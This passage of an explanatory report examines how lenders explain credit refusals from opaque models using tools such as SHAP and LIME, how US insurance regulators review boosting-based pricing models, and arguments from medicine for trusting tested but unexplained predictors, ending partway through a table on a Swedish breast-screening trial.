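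Even with a fixed baseline, splitting a joint penalty can keep the most useful reason out of the letter. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card use add 4 to z, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Splitting the 4 equally gives credit history and card use 2 each, so a letter with room for two reasons would name late payments and recent applications. Correcting card use alone would lower z by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the credit bureau had recorded the applicant's card use wrongly, she would have no reason to check it after reading the letter.

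The lender could instead rank factors by the effect of correcting each one alone, but that fails when either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty and the applicant has both. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the letter.

### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a loan applicant's data that would have reversed the decision, such as "$2,000 less card debt". Software searches for small changes that would get her approved, within limits the lender sets, such as not lowering her age.

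There are usually several such changes, and the lender has to choose among them. With the joint 40-point penalty, either lower card use or a clean payment record might have been enough, but she can change only her card use. A counterfactual may also have little to do with why the lender refused her. Doubling her income might get her approved even if her income was already above average, so a US lender couldn't simply list income as a principal reason.

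The advice may not work in practice either. An applicant who pays off her cards with a personal loan improves one input but worsens another. The lender may also have a new model by the time she reapplies.

Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested how well existing tools find these changes. The study was a joint project of FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford, with seven companies that sell such tools. They built models from US credit bureau records for 2009 to 2017 and treated anyone with a predicted default risk above 10 percent as refused. They then asked the companies for changes that each of 3,000 refused applicants could make within a year, preferably no more than four. These are averages across the tools:

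| Model | Changes proposed per applicant | Applicants those changes would get approved |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% |

For XGBoost, the most successful tool got 98 percent of applicants approved but proposed an average of 235 changes per applicant. The least successful tool proposed four and got 7 percent approved. For every model, at least a quarter of the proposed changes were outside the range that borrowers in the data had managed in a year.

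XGBoost and the large neural network used hundreds of inputs, so each input had little effect by itself. The counts exaggerate how much an applicant would have to do, because paying off one card can improve several inputs at once. Blattner and colleagues warn against treating the result as an argument against complex models, since a simple model may also leave out many things a person could do to become a lower risk. But a lender that wants to give refused applicants short, practical advice will find it harder with a model this large.

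### Does an explanation have to copy the model?

Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation matched the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and the lender could use it instead. If it matches in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 percent, and nobody can trust it without knowing which cases those are. The hypothetical bank refuses 15,000 people a year, so at that rate 1,500 refusal letters would contain wrong explanations. Rudin suggests calling such explanations "summaries of predictions".

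This is a strong argument against surrogate models, which are simpler models fitted to imitate the opaque one. LIME, a widely used surrogate tool, makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, runs the opaque model on them, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to her record. Even for people very like her, the formula only approximates the opaque model. The problem may also be worse than Rudin's 90 percent implies, because that figure measures only how often the predictions match. A surrogate that matches every prediction can still rely on inputs the opaque model doesn't use. The imitation of COMPAS may have relied on race in this way.

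The argument is weaker against a statement about one decision. A lender can check "You would have passed with $2,000 less card debt" by running the model once with the lower debt, so the statement doesn't depend on an imitation of the model. Shapley values for a given baseline also come directly from the model's outputs. A refusal letter covers a single decision, so it needs only a true statement about that decision.

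The claim "card use was a principal reason" is not specific enough to test. Shanklin and colleagues point out that an explanation can only be accurate or inaccurate relative to a specific claim, and a list of reasons doesn't specify whom the lender compared the applicant with or how it divided joint effects. Once the lender has settled both, it can test the claim. Rudin's argument therefore doesn't rule out accurate letters from an opaque model, but it does mean that a good average score for an explanation tool is no evidence that a particular letter is right. An additive model avoids the problem of joint effects, though its user still has to choose whom to compare the applicant with.

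### How the tools did on credit models

Blattner and colleagues also asked for the four inputs that did most to cause each of the 3,000 refusals. Nobody knew the true answers, so they used two indirect tests. They looked for other applicants with nearly the same values on the four named inputs and counted how many of them the model would approve. If it approved many, something else must have caused the refusal. They also improved the four inputs and measured how far the predicted risk fell. These are the average results for the complex models:

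| How the tool picked four inputs | Similar applicants approved | Change in predicted risk | Refused applicants who would then pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

SHAP did well, but LIME was hardly better than chance. LIME did much better on logistic regression, where improving the inputs it identified cut the predicted risk by 12 points, compared with 7 for SHAP. That may be because LIME fits a linear formula and logistic regression already is one.

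The tool's settings mattered as well as the choice of tool. Two of the entries used SHAP but ranked inputs by the size of their contribution, regardless of whether they raised or lowered the risk. Such a ranking can list a factor that helped an applicant as a reason for refusing her. For one of these two entries, the model approved 24 percent of similar applicants.

The results show that some tools can find inputs that affected a refusal, even in a model with hundreds of inputs, but not that the four named inputs were the most important. The credit bureau also required the researchers to hide many of the inputs' names, so they couldn't test the next step, in which the lender turns inputs such as "average change in retail card balances" into phrases for a letter.

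### When methods disagree

Two good tools often give different reasons for the same refusal. In the same study, pairs of tools that used the largest positive SHAP values agreed on average on 2.4 of the four inputs for logistic regression but only 1.8 for the complex models. Blattner and colleagues say that most of the disagreement comes from closely related inputs, such as mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. That seems to overstate the effect of related inputs, because when they grouped inputs by type of information, agreement on the complex models rose only to about 2.3. Letters based on two tools would still differ on nearly two of the four reasons.

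Practitioners have no settled way to choose between explanation methods that disagree. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84 percent said they ran into such disagreements in their daily work. In 86 percent of responses to a separate survey, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

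SHAP rankings are least reliable in the middle. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared the rankings across different models of credit card default in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest inputs kept roughly the same rank, while the ranks of those in between varied a lot. A lender could probably rely on the first reason in a letter more than on the third or fourth.

Some of this instability is unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are closely correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable, and complete at the same time. Suppose two inputs measure nearly the same thing, and a lender's model relies on one before retraining and the other after. A ranking that is faithful to the model will change, and one that stays the same will be wrong about one of the two versions. The lender can avoid this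 problem by not ranking either input above the other.

When computing the reasons for a decision, lenders can treat related inputs as one factor. Sudjianto and Burakov group card balance, credit limit and the share of the limit in use, since any two of them determine the third. This makes the letter to the applicant less specific, because the group's contribution doesn't show whether her balance was too high or her limit too low.

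### Contributions don't predict the effect of a change

An applicant who reads that card use counted against her will probably assume that using her cards less would help. That doesn't follow. Here are two invented models that differ only in how they treat card use, with a baseline applicant who uses 20 percent of her limit and a refused applicant who uses 60 percent:

| Card use | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
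|---|---|---|
| 20% (baseline) | 4% | 4% |
| 50% | 7% | 11% |
| 60% (refused applicant) | 9% | 9% |

In both models, card use contributes 5 percentage points to her risk. If she cuts it to 50 percent, her risk falls by 2 points in model A and rises by 2 points in model B.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result covers methods, including SHAP, whose contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline and which treat inputs separately whenever the model does. If a model is flexible enough, as most neural networks are, a user who sees only these contributions can't be sure of doing better than random guessing about whether raising an input would raise or lower the prediction. They also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. The result doesn't apply to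 linear models, and simpler methods work for extremely small changes to an input. For other cases, they recommend rerunning the model on the changed data.

The theorem is consistent with the FinRegLab and Stanford study, in which improving the inputs that SHAP identified lowered the risk, because the theorem concerns what a user can count on for every model of a given kind, while the study measured averages on a few credit models. SHAP worked well on those models, but a lender can't assume it will work well on its own. A monotonic constraint that prevents predicted risk from falling as card use rises helps, because it rules out model B.

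The theorem matters more for a European explanation of what would have changed the result than for an American refusal letter, which only has to name the factors behind the decision.

### Rebuilding predictions from explanations

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tried another test. If explanations really describe how a model uses its inputs, someone should be able to rebuild its predictions from them. For each input, they averaged the contributions at different values to get a curve, and then added the curves together to make a new predictor. They applied this to four types of opaque model and compared the results with models fitted directly to the data:

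| Predictor | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 |
| Additive model | 0.900 |
| Built from SHAP values | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Built from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer think these figures are some evidence against Rudin's position, because users of the black box keep its extra accuracy and learn nearly as much from the SHAP curves as they would from an additive model.

The same figures also support her side. The SHAP curves show roughly what an additive model does, but not the effects of combinations of inputs, which account for the remaining 0.017. The refusal letter is hardest to get right for an applicant whom the black box refuses because of such a combination. If the gap is only 0.017, many lenders might prefer to deploy the additive model, which gives each input's exact contribution.

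Two predictors can be equally accurate and still disagree about individuals, so a high AUC also doesn't prove that the rebuilt predictor agrees with the black box. When Selbæk and Hammer measured that agreement, the SHAP version reproduced about 80 percent of the variation in the black box's predictions, and the LIME version 54 percent. Selbæk and Hammer excluded the only credit dataset because most of its columns were yes-or-no facts, for which a curve has no shape to test.

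### Checks a lender can run

FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting*, a companion policy paper, urges regulators to say which qualities matter in explanation methods. Until they do, lenders have to set their own standards. Developers can design explanations that hide what a model relies on, so the validator should run the checks.

The bank can test whether its reasons are stable by recomputing them for a few thousand past refusals with a new random draw of baseline applicants. If the main reason often changes, the bank should use more baseline applicants and write down in advance how it picks them. It can also retrain the model and compare the reasons. These can differ without either set being wrong, because a letter only has to be true of the model that made the decision. But the bank will struggle to justify giving two people with the same file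 different reasons a month apart.

The bank can test agreement by comparing each factor's Shapley value with the effect of correcting that factor alone. The two match when factors don't interact. A large difference reveals a joint effect, such as the 40-point penalty, and the bank can then name both factors in the letter. Agreement between two SHAP programs with the same baseline is much weaker evidence, because they do nearly the same calculation.

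The bank shouldn't rely on general quality scores to judge explanations. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and checked whether common measures scored them worse than the intact ones. Two of the measures, complexity and sparseness, gave the intact explanation the better score in only about a third of cases.

The most direct check is to change the named factors and see whether the decision changes. Suppose the bank refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 10 percent:

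| Data given to the model | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| The refused applicant's own | 14% |
| The same, with the four named factors at baseline values | 8% |
| The same, with four other factors at baseline values | 13% |

Here, changing the named factors would have changed the decision. If changing them had lowered the risk only to 13 percent, the letter would be wrong or badly incomplete. The bank should change each factor as the letter describes it, so if the letter mentions card debt, the bank has to change the balance and card use together.

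An applicant with a 40 percent risk may stay above the limit whichever four factors the bank changes, as most applicants did in the FinRegLab and Stanford study. In that case, the bank should check that the named factors lower the risk much more than other factors do. These checks take only a few extra runs of the model, so the bank can do them for every refusal and hold back any letter that fails them until someone has found the real reasons.

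## Insurance regulators' review of opaque pricing models

Car insurers in the US often need a regulator's permission to start using a new pricing model. Many states require an insurer to file its prices with the insurance department, along with support for the model behind them, and some require approval before the insurer can sell policies at those prices. The insurer therefore has to explain its whole pricing model to an official. A US lender can start using a new credit model without a regulator's permission if it can give accurate reasons for its refusals, and it gives those reasons mainly to the people it refuses.

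### Rate standards and filing laws

Congress left insurance regulation to the states in 1945, so a national insurer may have to get one model past dozens of departments. They coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which writes guidance and model laws but has no authority over insurers. The main guidance on pricing models is NAIC's *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), which covers car and home insurance. The filing laws it lists fall into four groups:

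- Prior approval: the insurer waits for the department's consent.
- File and use, or use and file: the insurer files its rates shortly before or after it starts charging them.
- Flex rating: the insurer needs approval only for changes larger than a set percentage.
- No file: the insurer sets its rates without filing them.

Whatever the filing law, states typically require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. An excessive rate is unreasonably high for the coverage, and an inadequate one is too low to pay the expected claims. Rates are unfairly discriminatory if differences in price don't match differences in expected claims or expenses. Charging a 22-year-old more than a 45-year-old is fair in this sense if 22-year-olds cost the insurer more.

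This gives accuracy more legal weight in insurance than in lending. An insurer whose boosting model predicts claims better than its old model can argue that the new prices are fairer under the statute because they follow expected costs more closely. The department still has to be able to check that claim. It also has to confirm that the model uses no prohibited factors, which in some states include education or occupation.

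### A premium the reviewer can check by hand

In 2020 most of the predictive models in car and home insurance were generalized linear models (GLMs), a family that includes logistic regression. For pricing, insurers usually fit the logarithm of the expected claims cost:

ln(expected cost) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying, the insurer can turn each weight into a multiplier. If the weight for a recent accident is 0.336, the multiplier is e^0.336, or 1.40. Here is a small invented rating plan with a base premium of $600:

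| Factor | Multipliers |
|---|---|
| Driver's age | 16 to 24: 1.80; 25 to 64: 1.00; 65 and over: 1.10 |
| Miles driven a year | Under 7,500: 0.90; 7,500 to 15,000: 1.00; over 15,000: 1.15 |
| At-fault accidents in three years | None: 1.00; one or more: 1.40 |
| Area | Rural: 0.85; suburban: 1.00; city: 1.25 |
| Insurance score | High: 0.80; neutral: 1.00; low: 1.30 |

A 22-year-old in the city who drives 6,000 miles a year, has had one accident and has a high insurance score pays

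$600 × 1.80 × 0.90 × 1.40 × 1.25 × 0.80 = $1,360.80.

A reviewer can check the plan line by line. It adds 40 percent to the premium of any driver who has had an accident, so the reviewer can ask the insurer to show that these drivers cost about 40 percent more than otherwise similar drivers.

A boosting model has no such line. An accident might add 25 percent to one driver's price and 70 percent to another's, depending on age, area and the driver's other answers. The invented plan has 14 multipliers but 162 combinations of answers, and a boosting model can give each combination its own price.

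The NAIC calls GLMs "relatively transparent", but a readable table can still mislead. A GLM treats its data as fully reliable, however little there is. If the 1.10 for older drivers rests on 40 claims, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.5 given random variation alone, and the table would not show that uncertainty. The last line is even less transparent, because the insurance score comes from a separate model that a vendor may keep secret.

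### What reviewers ask about a boosting model

The questions for random forests and gradient boosting are in NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022). Each has a level from 1, for what a reviewer needs in order to begin, to 4, for what a reviewer usually requests only with serious concerns about the rates. These are some of the main ones:

| What the reviewer asks for | Level |
|---|---|
| A list of the inputs, with a definition and rationale for each | 1 |
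| The number of trees, their maximum depth and the learning rate | 1 |
| A chart of how important each input is | 1 |
| A plot of each input against predicted claims, with a rational explanation | 1 |
| A comparison of predicted and actual claims on held-out data | 1 |
| Evidence that the model is stable over time | 2 |
| Five to ten sample customers, with the model's output for each | 2 |
| The effect on premiums of small changes in one fact | 3 |
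| Inputs the insurer considered and dropped | 4 |

The settings in the second row roughly indicate how complicated the model is. The NAIC considers a maximum depth of eight or more extremely high. A tree with a depth of eight can sort drivers into 256 groups, some defined by eight facts at once. If a model with fewer trees does about as well, reviewers should prefer it.

The importance chart shows reviewers which inputs to focus on. Inputs at the top affect premiums the most, and those at the bottom may not be worth including. An insurer can compute importance in several ways, so it has to say which one it used.

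Reviewers use the plots instead of the multiplier table to see how each input affects the predictions. The most common is the partial dependence plot, though insurers can also submit Shapley plots. To draw a partial dependence plot for age, the insurer sets every customer's age to 20, averages the predictions, and repeats this for 21, 22 and so on. The NAIC warns that this method assumes the inputs are independent, so some of the customers it averages may have combinations of traits that can't occur.

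Averaging can also hide the interactions between variables that make the model opaque. Suppose a powerful engine raises predicted claims by $200 for young drivers and lowers them by $200 for older ones. If half the customers are young, the plot for engine power is flat, and a reviewer would conclude that engine power doesn't matter. The insurer should draw a separate plot for each age group, but it has to know in advance which groups to separate.

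For the held-out test, insurers usually submit a lift chart. They sort policies by predicted claims, divide them into equal groups, and compare the predictions with what happened. These are invented results for five groups:

| Group | Average predicted claims | Average actual claims |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | $250 | $270 |
| Second | $380 | $390 |
| Third | $500 | $490 |
| Fourth | $660 | $650 |
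| Highest risk | $1,010 | $1,000 |

The riskiest fifth cost 3.7 times as much as the safest, and the predictions are close in every group. The insurer also submits the same chart for the data used to build the model. If actual claims rise much more steeply in that chart, the model has overfitted, which NAIC says tree-based models are "notorious" for. But a good lift chart doesn't show whether the price is right for a particular kind of driver within a group, which is what the rule on unfair discrimination is about.

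The insurer's documentation should also let someone reproduce the rate for any hypothetical customer. A boosting model can meet this requirement because software can print its trees as a long series of if-else statements. A reviewer could run them and get the right premium to the cent without learning why it is so high. But the reviewer can use this check to catch an insurer that charges something other than what it filed.

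I expect the dropped inputs to matter more than their place at level 4 suggests. If an insurer tests 1,000 worthless inputs at the usual 5 percent significance level, about 50 will appear to predict claims. A reviewer who sees only those 50 can't tell how many others the insurer tested.

Few departments can do all this alone. Many have no actuary on staff, so NAIC staff review models for states that ask. According to a draft manual from NAIC (2025), these staff don't recommend approval or rejection, and they don't test for correlation with characteristics such as race. To limit their workload, the draft generally restricts reviews to the 20 largest insurance groups and to vendors operating in at least ten states, with no more than two new models per state each month. The draft's document checklist covered only GLMs at that point. Some states have gone further. Arizona DIFI's *Predictive Modeling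 Checklist*, for example, already includes boosting, decision trees and random forests.

An additive model is a possible compromise for an insurer that wants to fit curves without using hundreds of decision trees. The association has written a separate appendix for such models, which its staff describe in *Non-GLM Model Documentation* (Kloese, Yu and Perez, 2024).

### Does a predictive input need a reason?

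An input can predict claims well even though nobody knows why. The best-known case is the credit-based insurance score, which uses a person's credit file to predict insurance claims instead of loan defaults. According to slides from the Nevada Division of Insurance, such scores make up most of the predictive models it reviews.

The Federal Trade Commission studied these scores in a 2007 report to Congress on car insurance and found that they predict claims, but it couldn't determine why. People who are careful with money may also drive carefully, or people with little money may be more likely to claim for a small dent that others would pay for themselves. An insurer pays the claim either way, so it may not care which explanation is right when it sets prices.

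NAMIC, a trade group for mutual insurers, objected that a draft of the 2020 paper from the regulators' association called for regulators to demand a causal or intuitive link for every rating factor, a requirement NAMIC said had "no basis in controlling law". R Street, a free-market think tank, also complained that the draft proposed new rating standards. Its *Some States Jumping the Gun on Predictive Modeling Review* criticised Washington and Maine for already demanding details that insurers had not previously had to disclose about models that use credit scores.

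The insurers have a good legal argument, since the statutes compare prices with expected costs and an unexplained correlation can reflect a real difference in cost. Intuition is also a poor test, because people can invent a plausible explanation for nearly any input. Requiring one would mostly reward insurers that are good at inventing them. Testing inputs on new data protects better against chance correlations. If the insurer takes the 50 inputs that passed by chance in the earlier example and retests them on new policies, only two or three should pass again.

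But testing a model on held-out policies can't show that an input is acceptable, because an input that predicts claims by acting as a proxy for race will predict them on those policies too.

Under the tree appendix, reviewers should get a rational explanation for each input, but "proving causation is neither practical nor expected". If the insurer can't explain an input, the reviewer may examine it more closely, though the appendix doesn't tell the reviewer to reject it. This approach seems about right to me for ordinary inputs, and the appendix leaves the hardest cases to the states.

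The FTC found that using credit scores in car insurance raised the average predicted risk of Black drivers by 10 percent and of Hispanic drivers by 4.2 percent. It tested whether the scores were standing in for race by adding race to its statistical model. Only a small part of the scores' effect disappeared, so most of their ability to predict claims held within each group. The FTC also tried to build a score that was as accurate but had a smaller effect on these groups, and failed. A regulator could accept these findings and still decide that the price differences are unfair. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts don't allow credit scores in car insurance pricing, while most states allow them with restrictions.

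### Testing outcomes in Colorado and New York

Colorado's SB 21-169, passed in 2021, regulates a pricing model's results. It covers outside consumer data, such as credit scores, shopping habits and education, and any algorithm that uses such data. An insurer breaks the law if its use of the data correlates with race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic and leads to disproportionately bad outcomes for people with that characteristic, beyond what claims and costs reasonably justify.

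Suppose a model charges one group 15 percent more than everyone else, but the group's claims cost only 10 percent more. The insurer can defend 10 points of the price difference but has to explain the other 5. A regulator can make this comparison as easily for a boosting model as for a generalized linear model (GLM), because the comparison requires only prices and claims.

The comparison requires knowing people's race, which insurers generally don't record. In September 2023 Colorado's insurance division published a draft testing rule under which life insurers would estimate race from applicants' names and addresses. If approval rates for a group were significantly lower and the gap was at least five percentage points, the insurer would have to investigate which inputs were responsible.

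The division finished the governance rule first. Since November 2023, the rule has required life insurers to document, oversee and monitor their use of outside data and models. The division extended it to car and health insurers in October 2025. The testing rule was still a draft at that point, so Colorado had no binding numerical test of what the models do.

New York's Department of Financial Services issued guidance in July 2024, Insurance Circular Letter No. 7. A circular letter explains how the department interprets existing law and doesn't create new law. The department expects an insurer to check whether its outside data or AI system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer must have a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for using it, and must look for a less discriminatory alternative that meets the same need. The department also expects insurers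 to show a rational relationship, not just a correlation, between each input and the risk.

Under the letter, an insurer that refuses someone coverage or charges them more must give specific reasons, even if it relies on a vendor's proprietary algorithm.

### The association's AI bulletin and questionnaire

In December 2023 the association adopted a bulletin on AI that each state can choose to issue. The bulletin reminds insurers that decisions made or supported by AI must comply with existing insurance law, including unfair discrimination laws, and tells them to keep a written programme for managing AI systems (PropertyCasualty360, 2024). *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that 23 states and Washington, D.C., had adopted it by early 2026.

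The association wrote a questionnaire that examiners can use to check what insurers actually do. Twelve states, including California, Colorado and Florida, began testing it in March 2026. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that the working group renamed it from "AI Systems Evaluation Tool" to "AI Risk Evaluation Supplement" to reduce confusion, since it isn't a certification, a rating or a new law. States don't have to use it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (2025). NAIC (2026) planned two more rounds of public comment and a vote at its fall meeting, according to its papers for an August 31 meeting.

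The September draft of NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* counts GLMs as machine learning and warns that they too can discriminate unfairly. Insurers therefore have to count GLMs despite their simplicity, but they report them separately from generative AI and other models. The draft also adds a question about how the insurer "ensures explainability and transparency" in models that make or recommend decisions.

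The draft's most detailed questions concern high-risk models, but the insurer sets the criteria for high risk. An insurer could classify its boosting model as moderate and avoid most of these questions. The examiner can ask for an inventory of all the insurer's models with the risk level of each, which makes this easier to spot.

A model law would give states something firmer to enact. The working group discussed next steps on one in September 2025, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2025), and heard about a separate model act from a national group of state legislators. The minutes of its August 2026 meeting record no action on either. Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* (2025) also describes the association's proposed framework for regulating companies that sell data and models to insurers. Individual states are still deciding what approach to take. Insurance Journal's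 *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the state's insurance department asked insurers how they use AI and planned a public workshop.

### The European opinion

In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published an opinion on AI governance, addressed to national supervisors. The opinion explains how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the AI Act does not classify as high-risk. Because the Act classifies AI pricing for life and health insurance as high-risk, the opinion matters most for products such as car and home insurance.

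EIOPA wants insurers to be able to explain a system's results in a way that suits the audience, so a supervisor may need much more detail than a customer. It doesn't ban opaque models, but if an insurer can't fully explain one, EIOPA expects it to compensate with other safeguards, such as closer human oversight and limits on what the system may do. How much an insurer has to do depends on the risk. EIOPA planned to review in August 2027, two years after publishing the opinion, how supervisors were applying it.

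### Safeco v. Burr and the notice to customers

US insurance customers have weaker federal rights to an explanation than loan applicants. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give their principal reasons for rejecting an applicant, but it applies to credit, so insurers have no such duty under it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act does require insurers to notify people when they refuse coverage or increase a charge because of a credit report, but it is unclear what counts as an increase for a new customer, who has no previous charge.

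In *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a new customer's first price counts as an increase if it is higher than the customer would have paid had the insurer ignored the credit report. Safeco hadn't sent notices to new customers, on the theory that a first price can't be an increase. GEICO, the other insurer in the case, compared each price with what the customer would have paid with a neutral credit score, and the court accepted that method.

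In the invented rating plan, the neutral multiplier is 1.00. The 22-year-old with a high score pays less than the neutral price of $1,701, so the insurer owes no notice. With a low score, the same driver would pay $2,211.30, or $510.30 above neutral, and the insurer would have to send a notice. The customers had argued that everyone who missed the best price should get a notice. The court thought notices sent so widely would become a formality that people ignored.

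A boosting model makes the comparison slightly harder, because the score's effect varies from person to person. The insurer has to run the model again for each customer, replacing their score with a neutral one. If the model uses dozens of facts from the credit file instead of a score, the insurer also has to decide what a neutral credit file looks like.

Safeco still won. The customers could get the damages they wanted only if the violation was willful, which the court held includes reckless violations. The court found Safeco's reading of the law wrong, but not unreasonable enough to be reckless.

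Many states also require insurers to explain an adverse action. Under the legislators' model act on credit information, an insurer must describe the main factors behind the action, up to four, and "poor credit history" is too vague. But these explanations cover only the credit part of the price. A customer who pays more mainly because of a combination of age, area and car may never learn this from a notice, though the department can ask about such combinations before the insurer sells the policy.

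### How insurers use models they don't file

An insurer can benefit from a boosting model without filing it. The insurer first fits the GLM, then trains the boosting model on the GLM's errors. Suppose the GLM has a multiplier of 1.80 for young drivers and 1.20 for powerful cars, so it predicts that a young driver with a powerful car will cost 2.16 times the base. The boosting model's correction raises that prediction to 2.8 times the base. The insurer checks the correction on held-out policies, then adds a multiplier of 1.30 to the table for young drivers with powerful cars.

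The reviewer sees one extra multiplier with an obvious explanation, and the filed table itself sets the price, so nobody needs a post-hoc explanation of it. The insurer loses any accuracy that came from the hundreds of smaller combinations it left out. It can measure that loss by comparing the improved GLM with the boosting model on the same held-out policies. If the loss is small, there is no reason to file the boosting model.

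Some insurers may prefer to use the opaque model to sort customers into 20 risk tiers, then file a table with a multiplier for each tier. The plan then looks readable, but the model that assigns the tiers is still opaque. The NAIC tells reviewers to treat such a model as a sub-model and examine it in the same way as the main one.

Regulators usually give underwriting and claims models less scrutiny in advance, because choosing which claims to investigate doesn't change a filed rate. At the NAIC's August 2026 meeting, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, described what insurers tell him about AI. According to the minutes, they typically say that they don't use it for underwriting, or that they monitor it if they do. In underwriting, it usually turns unstructured material into structured data, and in claims it helps write summaries for adjusters. When asked about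 governance, insurers most often say that a person is involved, but Imsirovic had seen little documentation of this.

Human review is a weak safeguard if the reviewer has 200 files a day and no way to tell why the model flagged a given file. Imsirovic suggested asking for examples in which a reviewer changed or stopped a result. An insurer that can't get a boosting model approved for pricing may still be able to use it to decide whose claim to investigate, and the department might not look at the model until an examination years later.

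## Fields that accept unexplained predictors on trial evidence

Insurance reviewers ask for a rational explanation of each input in a pricing model, but doctors and weather forecasters often use treatments and models that nobody can fully explain, as long as tests show that they work. The strongest case for deploying an opaque model comes from experience in medicine and weather forecasting.

### The argument from medicine

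In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued against the view that experts should be able to justify their advice by explaining what causes what. A structural engineer can do this because she knows the loads and materials and can calculate whether a bridge will stand. London thinks medicine is different because doctors know far fewer of the relevant causes.

Doctors have often used treatments they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, although how it works is still uncertain.

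Plausible explanations have led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. They stopped the trial early because more people in the treated group than in the control group got lung cancer and died.

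London concludes that where causes are poorly understood, careful testing is a better reason to trust a treatment than a theory of how it works. He applies the same standard to opaque models and argues that regulators should allow a model only for specific tasks that tests have shown it does reliably, much as they approve a drug for a specific illness. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because it is simpler, some patients go undiagnosed and others have unnecessary tests. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is good evidence of benefits that make up for these harms.

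London also responds to the case of the pneumonia models that rated asthma patients as low risk. Those models were right about the risk of dying under normal care, but the hospital wanted to know the risk of sending someone home, which the records couldn't show for any patient. He proposes stating the task precisely and testing the model on it. This explains well what went wrong, but it took a readable rule to reveal the mismatch between the two risks.

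London wants developers to test a model on several datasets, compare it with current care in a trial that measures what happens to patients, and keep checking it afterwards. His argument gives little support to a hospital that has only a held-out AUC for its model.

### Reliability as a reason for trust

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) give a more general account they call computational reliabilism. They argue that a doctor is justified in believing a model's result if it comes from a process that usually gives correct results, even if no one can follow that process. Evidence of reliability includes tests against known answers, stable results when conditions change, a record of successful use, and expert knowledge built into the design.

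Durán and Jongsma limit their claim to justified belief. A doctor may have good reason to believe that a tumour is malignant and still need to find out whether the patient wants surgery. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues find some of the argument compelling but think this gap between justified belief and justified action gives reasons for fear. Durán and Jongsma say in their *Response to our reviewers* that the commentators' most prominent worry was whether reliabilism can replace transparency.

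Theories of this type also face an old difficulty, which is that a process is reliable only for some range of cases, and someone has to choose the range. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, predicted sepsis well under the company's own definition but not under Michigan's. So even when a model is called reliable, a hospital still doesn't know whether it will be reliable there, which is what matters most to the hospital. The comparison with drugs has the same weakness, because a model's inputs depend on local equipment and record-keeping, while an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital.

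Some bioethicists reply to London that patients benefit from a prediction only if doctors use it well, so a less accurate model that doctors understand may save more lives than a more accurate one that they misread or ignore. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors working with AI more accurate. Both claims are about how doctors use a model's output, which the model's score on held-out data doesn't measure.

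### A randomised trial in breast screening

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients' doctors use the model, so the two groups are alike on average in everything else. Researchers then compare the patients' outcomes. The result includes the effects of doctors ignoring the model or trusting it too much.

The largest such trial of AI in breast screening is Sweden's MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to normal screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI.

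The AI, a neural network, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the image.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The detection rates in this table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* and the rest from the final results:

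| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
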